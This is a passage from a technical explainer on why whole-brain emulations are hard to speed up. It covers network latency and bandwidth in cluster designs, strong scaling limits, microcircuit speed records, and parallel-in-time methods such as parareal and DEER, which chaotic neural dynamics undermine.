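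Each processor could instead wait only for the processors that send it messages directly. The same choice arises in simulations of computer networks. In *Conservative Synchronization of Large-Scale Network Simulations*, Park, Fujimoto and Perumalla compared synchronous and asynchronous methods for simulating networks with millions of machines, and warned that an unsuitable method can severely slow the simulation. In a brain simulation with local synchronization, a processor that falls behind delays only its neighbours at first, though the delay may spread. If a different processor is slow at each step, many of the delays never reach the rest of the machine, but a processor that is always slow will eventually slow the whole machine.

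### A design for a billion neurons at a hundred times real time

Kauth and colleagues worked out what a machine with local synchronization would need to reach S = 100. They chose that speed because neuroscientists want to study learning over long periods. They also required every run to be exactly repeatable, so the machine can't ignore late spikes. Their model has a billion neurons, about a sixteenth of the number in the human cortex, with 10,000 synapses each. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the machine has one microsecond for each step's computing and communication.

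Based on early tests with reprogrammable chips, they assumed 1,000 neurons per node, for a total of a million nodes. The nodes form a grid that follows the cortical sheet, and each covers a square of tissue 0.11 millimetres across. The model places 40% of a neuron's targets in a cluster within half a millimetre of it and 20% in three clusters up to about 8 millimetres away. The other 40% are further away and receive their spikes through white matter.

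A white matter signal at 60 metres per second covers 6 millimetres in one timestep, the width of 53 nodes. In a grid where each node is linked only to its neighbours, a message would have to make 53 hops in a microsecond, at less than 20 nanoseconds per hop. The team considered this infeasible. Networks built to common standards were approaching 500 nanoseconds per hop, and the team estimated that even the best custom electronics would need around 100. On a test board with cables of up to 1.5 metres, they measured 140 nanoseconds at a low data rate and 270 at a higher one. The signal takes only a few nanoseconds to cross such a cable.

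The requirement depends on the speed of axons and the size of each node's patch of tissue, so it would be the same for a whole human cortex. Larger patches would reduce it. With 100,000 neurons per node, a signal would cross only about five nodes per step, but each node would have a hundred times as much computing to do.

The team solved this by adding long-distance links. In one version, each node connects to its eight nearest neighbours and to nodes 3, 11 and 31 places away in the same eight directions, which uses all 32 connections on the test board. Two of the longest links cover 62 places, more than the 53 that the fastest axons require, so no message needs more than two hops per timestep. The long links also reduce traffic, because each message passes through fewer nodes. In a comparable network with four extra sets of links, the bandwidth needed per node fell from 10.6 to 1.3 terabits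 (trillions of bits) per second.

That bandwidth depends on how the machine distributes spikes. Each spike is a 128-bit message that states which neuron fired and when. The traffic a node generates is its number of neurons multiplied by their firing rate, by S and by the message size. A node with 1,000 neurons firing 10 times per second would generate 128 megabits per second at S = 100. But if every node received every spike, each would have to handle 128 terabits per second, a million times as much. Traffic is lowest when the machine sends one copy of a spike along each shared stretch of route and duplicates it only where the paths divide. This needs routing tables, which the machine would have to keep updating as learning changed the emulated brain's connections.

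Kauth and colleagues preferred a method that needs no tables. A spike first travels over long links to evenly spaced nodes, each of which passes it to the surrounding nodes that need it. Every node within 1.5 millimetres also receives the spike directly, because many of a neuron's targets are nearby. This method takes 2.3 terabits per second per node, compared with 1.3 for the method with tables.

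To keep the simulation exact, each node tells its neighbours when it has finished sending the spikes they need for the current step. Two rounds of this per timestep guarantee that every spike makes at least two hops. The team then simulated the links, routers and buffers in detail. With 100-nanosecond hops and no other delays, two hops per step would allow a speed factor (S) of just under 500. Adding 500 nanoseconds per step to update the neurons reduces this to about 140. When the team also limited each cable to 72 gigabits (billions of bits) per second, enough in theory to carry the 2.3 terabits, the machine reached only S = 81. It reached 100 with 92.5 gigabits per cable, or with 200-nanosecond hops and 50% more bandwidth than that. Reaching S = 100 therefore requires a hop latency of 100 to 200 nanoseconds and 3 to 4.5 terabits per second at each node, compared with the 1.6 terabits per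 second of a LineShine node.

Kauth and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf technology could meet these requirements. They relied on calculations, simulations and measurements of individual links, and did not build a machine with a million nodes. They also left out power consumption and the time needed to fetch synapses from memory. Their bandwidth figures may be too high, because they assumed a firing rate of 10 spikes per second, which is about three times that of the microcircuit and above most estimates for the human cortex. A lower rate wouldn't relax the latency requirement, because even a single spike has to arrive on time. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, a machine that Kauth and others later built from 35 of the same kind of board ran the microcircuit at S = 20.

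The required bandwidth is proportional to S, so the design would need about 23 terabits per second per node at S = 1,000 and 23,000 at S = 1,000,000. The time available for each hop is inversely proportional to S. At S = 1,000, a timestep lasts 100 nanoseconds, which is too short for two hops at the team's lower limit of 100 nanoseconds each. If the nodes were 10 centimetres apart, the machine would be about 880 times the size of the tissue it simulates, and the speed of light would still allow S = 3,800. This design would therefore fail at S = 1,000 because its electronics handle messages too slowly.

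## Why adding processors stops making a brain simulation faster

Adding processors to a simulation gives each one fewer neurons to compute, but the time they spend exchanging spikes does not shrink. Beyond some number of processors, the exchange takes up most of the time, and adding more makes the run slower. Using more processors to finish a problem of fixed size sooner is called strong scaling. Weak scaling means enlarging the problem along with the machine, so that each processor keeps the same amount of work. Good weak scaling lets a computer simulate a larger brain, but running a particular brain faster requires strong scaling.

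The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967. Suppose a fraction f of a program's running time goes on work that processors cannot share, and n processors share the rest. The program then runs faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

If 1% of the work can't be shared among processors (f = 1%), a hundred processors make the program about 50 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. A thousandfold speedup requires f to be less than 0.1%. Brain simulations usually speed up less than Amdahl's law predicts, because the law assumes the unshared part takes a fixed time, whereas exchanging spikes usually takes longer as processors are added.

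### A running time with a floor

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, tested how far ordinary computers could go. They wanted to study learning, which takes hours or days of biological time, so speed mattered more to them than the number of neurons. They described the wall-clock time T needed to simulate one biological second on n processor cores as

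T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

The first term is computing time, where α is the time one core would need alone and n is the number of cores dividing the work. The other two terms are communication time. In the second, β is the time for one round of messages. Cores first swap spikes in pairs, then each pair swaps with another pair, and so on, so 64 cores need six rounds. The third term is the time to move the spike data itself. It approaches the constant γ as n grows, because every core receives the spikes of all the others. For some message sizes, the communication software passes the data around a ring of cores instead, and the second term becomes β(n − 1).

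Suppose that, for each simulated second, a network needs 10 seconds of computing on one core, and each core added to a ring adds another millisecond of exchange time. Ignoring the third term, 10 cores run the network in about real time, 100 cores run it at S = 5, and 1,000 cores are back at about real time. The best number of cores for a ring is √(α/β), which is 100 here. Halving either the computing time or the exchange time per core would raise the top speed only from 5 to about 7.

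Zenke and Gerstner ran their tests on up to four machines with 16 cores each, connected by Ethernet. Their smallest network had 4,000 neurons and about 320,000 synapses. On a single machine, adding cores made the simulation up to about ten times faster, but the gains stopped at 12 cores. Across several machines, their own simulator, Auryn, slowed down with every core they added, because communication took most of the time. The simulators NEST and NEURON kept getting faster because they were slower to begin with and had more computation to divide among the cores, but they remained slower than Auryn.

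A larger network of 25,000 neurons and 34 million synapses, spread over the four machines, could not run in less than about 0.2 seconds per simulated second (S = 5). Communication was only part of the reason, since computing still took a significant share of the time. Zenke and Gerstner found that delivering spikes to synapses scaled poorly at high core counts. Neurons fire in an unpredictable order, so delivery reads scattered parts of a large synapse table. Zenke and Gerstner suspected that the cores on each machine were competing for access to shared memory, but they did not test this directly.

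Replacing NEST's precise equation solver with a cruder one made the 4,000-neuron network run more than ten times faster on one core, but simplifying the arithmetic reduces only α, which limits how much it helps. Zenke and Gerstner concluded that it would be hard to simulate networks of this size at more than ten times real time on ordinary computers. They expected the faster Ethernet then coming into use to reduce communication delays five- to tenfold, after which something else would limit the speed.

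They also varied the synaptic delay from 0.2 to 20 milliseconds. Since the cores exchange spikes once per minimum delay, this changed the number of exchanges from 5,000 to 50 per simulated second. Longer delays let the simulation benefit from more cores, while at the shortest delays adding cores only slowed Auryn down. A delay of 20 milliseconds for every synapse is biologically doubtful, although the network's activity looked much the same. An emulation would have to use the delays of the brain it copies, so its designers could not lengthen them to gain speed.

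### Learning makes the work uneven

An emulated researcher has to form new memories, so its synapses must change during the run. Zenke and Gerstner added a common learning rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on the order in which its two neurons fire. In a third network, of 10,000 neurons, learning multiplied the running time on one core by about 2.5 in Auryn and 3.5 in NEST.

Learning also made the cores wait for each other. In the 25,000-neuron network, two processes on one machine took nearly equal times per cycle while the synapses were fixed. Once the synapses could change, each process's work depended on how many spikes it handled, and the typical wait before an exchange rose from almost nothing to about 0.05 milliseconds. The network exchanged spikes every 0.8 milliseconds of biological time, so that wait at every exchange would by itself limit S to 16.

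The fastest version of the learning rule scaled badly. To update synapses, each process kept its own running record of every neuron's recent spikes and recomputed the whole record at every step. That work does not shrink as processes are added. A version that updated the records only when a spike arrived scaled well up to 32 cores but was slower overall, so high scaling efficiency is weak evidence of high speed.

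### Which part of the machine sets the limit

Cremonesi and Schürmann worked out what the bottleneck would be on modern supercomputers. They predicted performance by combining a description of each calculation with the measured properties of an Intel server processor and a fast network, and checked the predictions against real runs. They applied the method to three published models. The first has point neurons and the simplest synapses, in which a spike adds a fixed pulse of current. The second also has point neurons, but the effect of a spike depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, which adds computation at every step. The third has neurons with detailed branches and ion channels, and the same kind of voltage-dependent synapse.

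| | Point neurons, simple synapses | Point neurons, voltage-dependent synapses | Detailed neurons, voltage-dependent synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons one processor can run in real time | 39,000 | 790 | 4 |
| Main limit on one processor, data in main memory | Memory bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | Memory bandwidth (about 60% of the time), then caches and arithmetic |
| Main limit on a large cluster | Network latency | Network latency | Network latency |
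| Speedup if all data fitted in the fastest cache | 34 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read data from its main memory. In the calculations for filled memory, all three models used up this bandwidth before every core on the chip was busy, which supports Zenke and Gerstner's suspicion. As a simulated network of fixed size spreads over more processors, each holds less data, so memory limits speed less and the time to exchange messages limits it more. On large clusters, the main limit was always network latency, the delay before a message arrives, rather than network bandwidth, the rate at which data flows once it is moving.

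Cutting communication latency to a tenth would make large clusters much faster at simulating both kinds of point neuron. Detailed neurons need much more computation, so their simulations keep getting faster as processors are added, up to larger cluster sizes. On ten processors, a large network of simple neurons would run about 10,000 times faster than a detailed one, but on a large cluster the gap shrinks to about a hundredfold. No single tenfold hardware improvement would speed up the detailed model much for most sizes, because another part of the machine would immediately become the bottleneck.

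The bottom row of the table matters for the fastest machines built so far, which are fast largely because they keep data close to the processor cores. On these figures, doing so speeds up simulations of simple neurons far more than simulations of detailed ones. Cremonesi and Schürmann also left out long-term learning and considered only simulations in which all processors synchronize together.

### Speed records on the cortical microcircuit

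Schöfmann and colleagues collected the published results for the microcircuit, which the table converts to speed factors.

| Year | Machine | Size | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a computer built for brain simulation from small low-power cores | 9 boards | 0.05 |
| 2018 | NEST on server processors | 12 nodes | 0.4 |
| 2018 | Tesla V100 graphics processor | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with reorganized software | 12 boards | 1.0 |
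| 2022 | NEST on server processors | 1 node | 1.5 |
| 2022 | NEST on server processors | 2 nodes | 1.9 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000 | 345 nodes | 4 |
| 2023 | RTX 4090 graphics processor | 1 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, a cluster of reprogrammable chips | 35 boards | 20 |
| October 2026 | Graphcore Bow processors | 4 | 22.7 |
| October 2026 | Graphcore Bow processors | 8 | 15.6 |

Some runs give the neurons random background input, which takes extra work to generate, while others, including the neuroAIx run, use a constant current instead. But the differences between machines are much larger than this is likely to explain.

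Doubling the hardware for NEST in 2022 made the simulation only about 1.3 times faster. SpiNNaker initially ran the benchmark 20 times slower than real time because its designers had planned for steps of one millisecond and the benchmark used shorter ones. It reached real time a year later, after programmers redistributed the synaptic work in a way specific to this model.

According to Schöfmann and colleagues, most improvements on conventional processors, graphics processors and SpiNNaker followed advances in chip manufacturing. The neuroAIx cluster was an exception. It ran more than five times faster than the RTX 4090, even though its chips were made with a 28-nanometre process, several generations older than the RTX 4090's 5-nanometre process. Its designers, Kauth and colleagues, gave each chip a dedicated unit for routing spikes. The design is less flexible, because a new type of neuron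 or network often requires redesigning the circuits on the chips.

### How four processors beat eight

Graphcore's processors, which are sold for machine learning, each have 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of memory beside it. A read from this memory takes six clock cycles whatever the order of access, compared with about 30 for the A100's nearest cache. Four processors have 5,888 cores, so each core simulates about 13 neurons. Each core can run six threads (separate streams of instructions), for a total of 35,328 across the four processors.

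Schöfmann and colleagues mainly had to get each spike to the right cores without making every core search through every spike. They arranged the cores in a grid with 16 rows, called source groups, and 368 columns, called target groups. Each core stores only the synapses from neurons in its source group to neurons in its target group.

Each source group sends its list of spikes to the one matching core in each target group, and that core adds the synapse strengths to its own copy of the target group's input. The target group's 16 cores then sum their copies to get each neuron's total input. The busiest thread looks up about 4 spikes per step, compared with about 10 without the groups.

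Using more source groups would shorten the lists further but spread the work less evenly. A thread handles 2.7 active synapses per step on average, however the cores are grouped. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread handles about 18 with 16 source groups and 38 with 92. All cores must wait for the busiest one, so the team chose a grouping in the middle of the range. In Amdahl's terms, this waiting is time that can't be divided among processors, although no part of the work is inherently sequential.

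At S = 22.7, each step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 clock cycles. Each thread processes an average of only 2.7 synapses in that time, and most of the step goes to moving data and waiting.

With eight processors, the same network ran at 15.6 times real time, and each step took 6.4 microseconds. The extra processors halved each thread's average share to about 1.4 synapses, but the thread with the most work would have gained less, because its load depends on chance. More importantly, spikes now had to travel between twice as many chips. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that the neurons in this model need so little computing that keeping the network compact matters more than sharing the work. In the running-time formula, β now exceeded α/n. The four-processor machine, the smallest whose memory could hold the network, was the faster of the two they tested.

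A model with more computation per neuron could benefit from eight or more processors. The team also points to models whose activity stays local, since their processors would exchange less data. Neither change would help the microcircuit, and computational neuroscientists hope to reach S = 100. Despite their very different designs, the neuroAIx cluster and the Graphcore processors both need between 4 and 5 microseconds per step. Their results are three years apart but differ by only 11%.

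At 22.7 times real time, simulating a day of the microcircuit's activity takes about an hour, which would be useful for studying learning. But the record run used fixed synapses, so the effect of learning on its speed remains unmeasured.

### From a patch of cortex to a whole brain

If four Graphcore processors hold 300 million synapses, 150 trillion synapses would need about two million processors. They would have to store about a million gigabytes of synapse data, at the seven bytes per synapse Schöfmann and colleagues used. They would run as fast as the microcircuit simulation only if communication between patches of cortex added nothing to its 4.4 microseconds per step. Three network hops on a current supercomputer would take 3.2 microseconds, though spikes with longer delays could travel while the processors compute later steps.

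Supercomputers can hold such a network in fewer processors because they have far more memory per processor, but most of that memory is slower. Programmers also save space by not storing the synapses. Feng and colleagues' program, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, can recreate a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time the neuron fires. In a test, this method and better indexing together reduced memory use to 22% of the original amount. Recreating synapses works because a statistical rule generated the wiring and the synapses never change. An emulation of a particular person could not save memory this way, because it has to store that person's actual connections and alter them as the person learns.

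Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, similarly note that Digital Brain, the program behind the human-scale run on graphics processors, does not store individual synapses. They estimate that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion individually stored synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. The estimate covers memory and network construction but not simulation speed.

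Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as the two main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that network bandwidth never sets the limit, but they considered fixed networks of 10,000 to 100 million neurons, which produce little spike data compared with larger brains. With the exchange method in Zenke and Gerstner's formula, every processor receives every spike. A brain a million times larger therefore needs only about 20 more rounds of messages, because a million is about 20 doublings, but the amount of spike data grows a millionfold. Cremonesi and Schürmann found the same tendency when neurons fired more often, with latency mattering less, and memory bandwidth and eventually network bandwidth mattering more.

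Feng and colleagues divided a human-scale model among 294,912 processes, 16 to a node. On average, a process sends 357 bytes of spike data to each of about 19,000 others. That is about what 290,000 neurons firing three times a second would produce in 0.1 milliseconds, at four bytes per spike. Together, the processes generate about 105 megabytes of spike data per timestep.

If every node had to receive all of this once, its 1.6 terabit-per-second links would need about 530 microseconds, which limits S to 0.19. In the most favourable case, the 16 processes on a node would all need the same spikes, so the node would receive only 6.8 megabytes and the limit would rise to 3. The true limit is between these two values, well below the 31 to 93 that LineShine's latency would allow. The microcircuit has only about 25 spikes per timestep, or some 100 bytes, which the same links would carry almost instantly,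 so latency would set its limit.

Small messages also waste network capacity. A network link usually reaches its full rate only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes, and a 357-byte message sent alone would use about 4% of that rate. Feng and colleagues' program therefore bundles messages going the same way.

Adding nodes eases the bandwidth limit, because each node brings its own links and serves fewer neurons. The million-node design described in the last section simulates only a billion neurons, or 1,000 per node compared with LineShine's 4.7 million, and would need 3 to 4.5 terabits per second at each node to reach S = 100. At 1,000 neurons per node, a brain of 86 billion neurons would take 86 million nodes. Adding nodes does not reduce latency, so a machine with enough bandwidth would reach the latency limit next.

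### How fast the largest simulations run

The largest models run much more slowly than the microcircuit. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 areas of macaque visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 V100 graphics processors. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time (S ≈ 0.07). Each processor held 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit has, but the simulation ran about eight times slower than the microcircuit had on a single V100 in 2018. The programs and the networks' activity also differed, so the slowdown cannot be attributed entirely to communication, but Golosio and colleagues describe spike exchange between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

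Detailed neurons need far more hardware. A simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, had 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses spread over 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. Cremonesi and Schürmann's reference processor could run about four detailed neurons in real time. If a Fugaku node could also run about four of the mouse neurons in real time, the simulation would run about 16 times slower than real time even if communication took no time. This estimate is rough because the processors and neuron models are different.

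The human-scale run simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, partly because each processor handled about 3.4 billion synapses, compared with 75 million in the fastest microcircuit run. But even if the model scaled perfectly to about 630,000 processors, 45 times as many, it would reach only 0.4 to 0.7 times real-time speed.

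Feng and colleagues' LineShine run in 2026 had more synapses. When they enlarged the model and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the computing time stayed close to 2,900 seconds. This result, an example of weak scaling, shows that a bigger brain need not take longer to simulate if the machine grows with it, but it doesn't show how fast either one runs. The machine sustained 24.4 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, about 1.1% of its processors' theoretical peak, and arithmetic was a small part of the problem, as in the microcircuit.

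Their strong-scaling tests measure how much faster a model of fixed size runs on more nodes. The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and it ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many. A model of half the brain ran 3.7 times faster on 9,216 nodes than on 2,304, but doubling the nodes again made it only 1.5 times faster, because the processors no longer had enough computing to do while messages were on their way. The whole-brain model would have equally little work per node on about 37,000 nodes, but LineShine has 22,680.

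## Why each moment of brain activity must be computed after the last

A processor cannot compute a neuron's voltage at 5.1 milliseconds until it has the voltage at 5.0, because the later value depends on the earlier one. With a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds, each simulated second therefore takes 10,000 steps that must run in order. Adding processors divides up the neurons within each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulators, reports that NEURON speeds up in proportion to the number of processors until each one has fewer than about 100 equations to solve. A basic Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the classic model of how ion channels produce a spike, has four equations, so the limit is about 25 neurons per processor. Past that limit, a faster emulation has to take fewer steps or compute several moments at once.

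### What sets the length of a step

The spike is the fastest process in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, with the voltage shooting up and falling back within a millisecond or two, so it sets the longest usable time step. Tian and Zhou (2021), in *Design Fast Algorithms For Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks*, noticed that neurons evolve independently between spikes, so a simulator can treat the spikes separately. One of their methods solves part of the equations exactly, and another looks up the course of each spike in a table computed in advance. Both allow steps about ten times as long as usual, and they ran up to 8 and 10 times faster respectively. The networks kept the same average firing rate, and according to *Library-based Fast Algorithm for Simulating the Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks* (2021), the table method also preserved the distribution of spikes.

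The leaky integrate-and-fire neurons of the cortical microcircuit are easier, because their voltage obeys a linear equation between spikes. A simulator can use the exact solution:

V(t + h) = e^(−h/τ) V(t) + (1 − e^(−h/τ)) R I

Here h is the timestep, τ is the time the voltage takes to leak most of the way back to rest, and RI is the voltage that a steady input I would eventually produce. The formula is correct for any h if the input stays constant during the step. Schöfmann and colleagues use exact integration of this kind, so the timestep adds no error to the voltage's drift.

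Step length still matters for spikes. A simulator that checks the threshold only at the end of each step moves every spike to that moment, and it has to round synaptic delays to whole steps. Steps of 1 millisecond would cut the number of sequential steps to 1,000 per simulated second, but they would also make the microcircuit's shortest delays ten times longer. Long steps can also change how a network behaves. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) found that longer steps made simulated activity much more chaotic in networks whose units vary smoothly instead of spiking.

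An event-driven simulator jumps from one spike to the next instead of advancing in fixed steps. This shortens the chain only when spikes are rare. A microcircuit neuron receives about 12,400 spikes per second, more than the 10,000 fixed steps it would otherwise take. The whole network fires about 247,000 times per second, so handling its spikes one at a time would make the chain about 25 times as long. Event-driven updating saves arithmetic, but it would not shorten the chain for a single brain this active.

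For simple neurons, the computation needs about one sequential step per minimum synaptic delay. To use fewer steps, a machine has to start computing later moments before it has the results of earlier ones.

### Parareal: guess the future, then correct it

The simulator CORTEX already computes ahead on the assumption that no urgent spike is on its way. Parallel-in-time methods go further and estimate the state of the whole system at many future moments. Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici proposed the best-known of these methods, parareal, in 2001. It uses a slow, accurate "fine" solver and a fast, rough "coarse" solver.

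The stretch of time to be simulated is divided into N slices, with one processor (or group of processors) for each. The coarse solver first runs through all the slices in order and produces a rough starting state for each. Every processor then runs the fine solver over its own slice, all at the same time. Next comes a quick serial pass that corrects the starting states:

new state at the end of a slice = coarse(new start) + fine(old start) − coarse(old start)

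The last two terms measure how wrong the coarse solver was on that slice in the previous round. The processors repeat the fine runs and the correction until the starting states stop changing.

Suppose a leaky neuron's voltage is 10 millivolts above rest, with τ = 10 milliseconds and no input. This difference actually falls to 60.7% of its value every 5 milliseconds, but a coarse solver that takes one 5-millisecond step halves it.

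| Voltage above rest (mV) | After 5 ms | After 10 ms | After 15 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse guess | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| After one correction | 6.07 | 3.57 | 2.05 |
| After two corrections | 6.07 | 3.68 | 2.22 |
| Exact | 6.07 | 3.68 | 2.23 |

The 3.57 in the second row is half the new start of 6.07, or 3.03, plus 0.53, the amount by which the coarse solver fell short when it started from 5.00. Each correction makes at least one more slice exact, so after N corrections the answer is the same as the serial one, but the method has done far more work than the serial computation.

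If the fine solver takes time f per slice and the coarse one takes g, a serial run takes Nf. Parareal with K corrections takes Ng for the first guess and f + Ng for each correction, ignoring communication, so

speedup = 1 / ((K + 1) g/f + K/N)

In the example, a fine solver with steps of 0.1 milliseconds takes 50 steps per slice and the coarse solver takes one. Two corrections on three processors would make the calculation only 1.4 times faster. With 100 slices and the same solvers, three corrections would make it 9 times faster, ten would make it 3 times faster, and 33 or more would make it slower than a serial run. *Parareal with a physics-informed neural network as coarse propagator* (2023) therefore requires the number of corrections, K, to be much smaller than the number of slices, N.

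The speedup cannot exceed N/K, and every slice needs its own copy of the network. Splitting a human brain's activity into a hundred time slices would take a hundred machines, each able to hold the whole brain. Parareal therefore trades throughput for speed, using at least K machines for each unit of speedup. It also needs the input for the whole stretch in advance, so it could not compute an emulated person's side of a conversation past the point where the other speaker replies.

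The method suits the leaky neuron because an error in the starting voltage shrinks by itself. It is harder to apply to a network of spiking neurons. In 5 milliseconds, a microcircuit neuron receives about 60 spikes, many from neurons that were responding to other spikes within the same 5 milliseconds. A coarse solver that skips over these interactions can probably predict average activity but not which neurons fire.

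### Gap junctions and repeated rounds

Gap junctions act without delay, so the voltages of two joined neurons depend on each other at the same moment. Processors simulating the two neurons separately therefore cannot compute ahead. They could exchange voltages at every step and use each partner's last known value, but those values would always be slightly out of date, and shortening the steps to reduce the error would require more exchanges.

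In 2015, Hahne and colleagues added a different method, waveform relaxation, to NEST. Each processor starts with an estimate of how the voltages of connected neurons on other processors will change over a whole communication interval, and computes its own neurons from that estimate. The processors then swap the voltage curves they computed and repeat the interval until the curves stop changing. Like parareal, the method replaces waiting with estimates and repetition, but the processors divide up the neurons and all work on the same stretch of time.

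Whether this saves exchanges depends on the delays. If the curves settle after four rounds, the minimum delay is 1 millisecond and the timestep is 0.1 milliseconds, the processors exchange data four times per interval instead of ten. If the minimum delay is only 0.1 milliseconds, they exchange data four times, while a network without gap junctions would need only one exchange. On LineShine, where one network hop limits S to 93, four rounds would lower the limit to about 23. In the cortex, gap junctions mostly join inhibitory neurons that lie close together, so designers could avoid much of this slowdown by keeping joined neurons on the same processor.

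### Newton's method on a whole trajectory

Parareal's weakness is its coarse solver. *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (Lim, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, DEER, that doesn't need one. DEER starts with a guess for the state at every timestep, which can be all zeros. It then calculates the mismatch between each guessed state and the state that the guess for the previous timestep would lead to. A trajectory with no mismatches is the correct one. DEER looks for it with Newton's method, which replaces the true equations with linear approximations around the current guess, solves those, and repeats from the improved guess.

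This helps because a linear chain can be shortened. If one step multiplies the state by a and adds b, and the next multiplies by c and adds d, the two together multiply by ca and add cb + d, which is a single step of the same form. Processors can combine all the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs in pairs, and so reduce 10,000 steps to one in 14 rounds. Computer scientists have known for about fifty years that linear chains can be shortened this way and that large classes of nonlinear ones cannot. DEER handles a nonlinear chain by solving a series of linear ones.

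Lim and colleagues tested DEER on a V100 graphics processor, using an untrained recurrent neural network, in which each state feeds into the next. With one number per state and a million steps, the serial calculation took 8.7 seconds and DEER took 15 milliseconds, more than 500 times faster. With 64 numbers per state, DEER was only about 25% faster. The advantage shrinks because DEER uses a table of how each number in the state affects every other. The memory for this table grows with the square of the state's size, and the work of combining steps grows with the cube.

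The microcircuit has at least 77,169 numbers in its state, one voltage per neuron. A full table of how these numbers affect each other would have 6 billion entries per timestep and take up about 240 terabytes per simulated second at four bytes per entry. Combining the steps would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ multiplications for each Newton iteration, roughly a billion times the arithmetic of the ordinary simulation. Most entries for a single step are zero, since a neuron reaches only a few thousand others, but the zeros disappear quickly as steps are combined. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) proposed using simpler tables, which take less computation per iteration but need more iterations. A table that leaves out the effects of neurons on each other also leaves out most of what a brain simulation computes.

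Spikes cause a second difficulty. Newton's method approximates the equations with straight lines, which works best when they curve gently. A neuron just below threshold behaves very differently from one just above it, so no single straight line describes both.

Tests on spiking networks are few and small. *Bullet Trains* (2026) compared a parallel method of processing spikes with a sequential event-driven program for training networks to recognise speech. The parallel version took 0.28 seconds per batch of 64 recordings with 128 neurons in the hidden layer, and 1.0 seconds with 512. These networks are at least 150 times smaller than the microcircuit, and all their input is known before the run begins.

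### How chaos spoils the guesses

Even with unlimited memory, these methods work well only if errors fade. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) showed why, using the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, which measures the average rate at which a tiny disturbance grows or shrinks. After time t, the disturbance has changed by a factor of about e^(λt). If λ is negative, disturbances fade. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic, and a disturbance grows until the system ends up in a very different state. A better starting guess then helps little, because making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the useful forecast by only 6.9/λ, however long the forecast already was.

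Chaos also makes wrong answers hard to recognise. Suppose a guessed trajectory has a tiny error at the first step and then follows the equations perfectly. The total mismatch is tiny because every later mismatch is zero, yet in a chaotic system the trajectory ends far from the truth. A method that reduces mismatches has almost no mismatch left to reduce. Gonzalez and colleagues proved that this problem worsens exponentially with the length of the trajectory when λ is positive. When λ is negative, the time needed in favourable cases grows only with the square of the logarithm of the length.

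In their experiments, DEER's performance changed sharply at λ = 0. On an H100 graphics processor, it was about ten times faster than serial calculation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. For the Lorenz system, three simplified weather equations that are the standard example of chaos, it needed 30,000 iterations to compute 30,000 steps. One of the nine chaotic systems tested took only 697 iterations, so the results were less uniform than theory might suggest. All nine took between 2 and 14 iterations once the researchers replaced them with "observers", copies that receive partial measurements of the original system and are continually pulled back towards it.

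Parareal has the same trouble. *Stochastic parareal* (2021) tried to reduce the number of corrections needed for the Lorenz system by testing many randomly chosen starting states for each of 50 slices. At best it needed 16 corrections, in about a quarter of runs with 1,000 samples. Its fine solver took 75 steps for each coarse one, so by the formula above, 16 corrections give a speedup of about 1.8. *Towards Scalable Parallel-in-Time Turbulent Flow Simulations* (2012) found that parareal converged more slowly as the fastest process in a chaotic system became faster. A brain has spikes that last a millisecond and thoughts that last minutes, so it combines fast processes with long trajectories.

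Vargas, Falgout and colleagues reported the best results so far on chaotic equations in *Multigrid Reduction in Time for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2022). They measured simulated time in units of how long a small error takes to grow tenfold. On the Lorenz system, the standard method, which in its simplest form is equivalent to parareal, needed 10 iterations for two units and 64 for eight, and at ten units it had not converged after 100 iterations. Their version, which gives the coarse solver extra information about the directions in which errors grow, needed five iterations for ten units but 48 for twelve.

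On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a simple model of chaos in space and time, this version ran between 6.4 and 21.5 times faster than serial calculation. The authors knew of no earlier speedup for a chaotic problem. But the equation had only about nine directions in which errors grew, and correcting errors in nine directions gave the best speedup. Whether the method could work for a brain depends on how many such directions a brain has.

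### Whether the brain is chaotic

Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, analyzed model networks of up to about 10,000 neurons. Each neuron fired irregularly, and excitation and inhibition roughly cancelled, as they appear to in the cortex. The networks were chaotic, and the number of independent quantities needed to describe their activity was of the same order as the number of neurons and doubled when the network doubled in size. Disturbances erased information at about one bit per neuron per spike, comparable to the information a spike in sensory cortex is thought to carry.

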